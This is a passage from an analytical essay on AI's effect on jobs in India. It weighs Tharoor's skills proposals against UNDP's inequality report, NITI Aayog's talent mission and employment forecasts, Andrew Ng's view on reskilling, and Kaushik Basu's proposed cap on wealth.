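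The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried about countries with no such centres. In a report launched in Bangkok on 2 December 2025, it argued that AI may widen inequality between countries because they start from such different positions. Countries with good infrastructure, skilled workers and technology firms can use AI first and benefit from it, while people elsewhere face the disruption with less protection. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article about the report, says that China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, while about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline. Only about one in four city dwellers in the region, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

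UNDP presents this as a danger that governments can avoid. The title of its report alludes to the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest, but one precedent can't show that AI will have the same effect. The report's evidence on jobs is mostly about exposure, which measures what AI could do to jobs rather than how many have been lost. In one sample, 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's were highly exposed to automation. The evidence on unequal access is stronger, because people who are offline today can't use AI tools.

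UNDP wants governments to invest in basic skills before they buy technology, to share computing power and data across regions, and to fit their plans to what each country can manage. One of its suggestions is a South Asian project to build language models for local languages. Tharoor's April column proposes no such regional cooperation and treats other countries mainly as customers or competitors. At the report's launch, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in India, called for new training systems and wider social protection, according to UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025). Tharoor's programme is close to her proposal on training but leaves out social protection.

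### Is training enough?

The India AI Talent Mission, which NITI Aayog proposed in October 2025, resembles Tharoor's skills programme on a larger scale. It would put training schemes now scattered across many ministries under one body and bring AI into schools as well as universities. It would also try to attract Indian researchers home with grants, good salaries and a special visa. The most useful part for the people Tharoor worried about in November would be its flexible master's and doctoral courses for those already working in technology.

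NITI Aayog is also more open about how hard this is. An internship scheme run with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates, but completion rates are low. Schools are short of teachers who can teach AI, and few people are available to train them, since India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year.

NITI Aayog's job forecasts also show why training can't guarantee jobs. It expects revenue in IT services to grow by 3–9% a year, and the price clients pay per full-time worker to grow by 5–8%. Employment is roughly revenue divided by that price, so it could rise by nearly 4% a year if revenue grows by 9% and the price by 5%, or fall by more than 4% a year if revenue grows by 3% and the price by 8%. Better training can raise revenue by helping firms win contracts. But better-trained workers also get more done and cost clients more, so the same revenue supports fewer of them. Training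 adds jobs overall only if clients buy enough extra work.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, argues in Prokerala's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026) that current systems can't eliminate the vast majority of jobs, and that companies want more engineers when each one becomes more productive. India does lack AI specialists. NITI Aayog cites a Nasscom estimate that the country has only half of those it needs. But Ng points to rising job postings for software engineers in the United States, and these are a poor guide to India, where technology openings have fallen.

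The sceptics doubt that there will be enough jobs to train for. Kaul, in *Will AI destroy jobs?*, describes a 23-year-old data analyst who is repeatedly told to reskill, but not for what work. An article in Scroll.in argues that earlier machines took over only some kinds of work, so people could move to others, whereas AI may take over all of them. NITI Aayog draws the opposite lesson from history and says that printing presses and computers ultimately created millions of jobs. Neither argument from history settles the matter, because the outcome depends on whether AI learns the new work faster than people can retrain for it.

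Training is worth paying for in either case, since the shortages are real and an outdated degree helps nobody. But the firm with forty mainframe specialists and eight vacancies in cloud computing could train all forty well and still have no work for thirty-two of them. Those workers would need new demand for their skills, or an income while they looked for work.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank and adviser to the Indian government, considers a future in which that demand never comes. His June 2026 column for Project Syndicate, carried by The Manila Times, is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do any cognitive task a person can. Basu thinks such systems could leave billions of people without a livelihood, and that even a universal basic income might not be enough, because the few who controlled the technology could also come to control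 politics. He therefore suggests a "universal basic share", a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold.

Basu's cap on fortunes would be much harder to carry out than anything Tharoor proposes. Basu doesn't say what the limit should be, who would enforce it or where the excess would go, and billionaires could leave a country that tried it alone. The cap also wouldn't help a laid-off manager pay rent unless a government collected and distributed the money. But Basu takes seriously the possibility that there won't be enough paid work, which Tharoor's remedies can't deal with. Unemployment pay for people who are retraining would be a far more modest step, and it would be useful even if Ng is right.

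### Who answered him?

Several outlets ran Tharoor's syndicated columns. The Nepali site Khabarhub ran the April column on 9 April, a day after Asialink published it, with an author note that identified him as a sitting MP and committee chair. Arab News reprinted the May column as *India’s new globalization raj*, with a disclaimer that the views were his own. The reprints show that editors thought the columns worth running, but are little evidence that they persuaded readers.

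Exam-coaching companies turned the November article in The Hindu into study notes, and Business Today wrote it up. In a caption, the magazine has Tharoor saying that Indian IT workers must "reinvent or perish". Neither that phrase nor the headline's "IT apocalypse" appears in the passages it quotes from him, so it would be unwise to attribute either to him without finding it in the original.

There is no known reply to any of these columns from an economist, an industry leader or another politician, though there may be some, particularly on social media or in Indian-language newspapers, where they are easy to miss. Arun's criticism of the centres came out before Tharoor's April column, and Kaul, Ng and Modi were talking about AI and jobs in general. People may have found little to dispute in the columns. Although Tharoor sits in opposition, his proposals for the centres are close to what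 Sitharaman and Krishnan told an industry summit in July.
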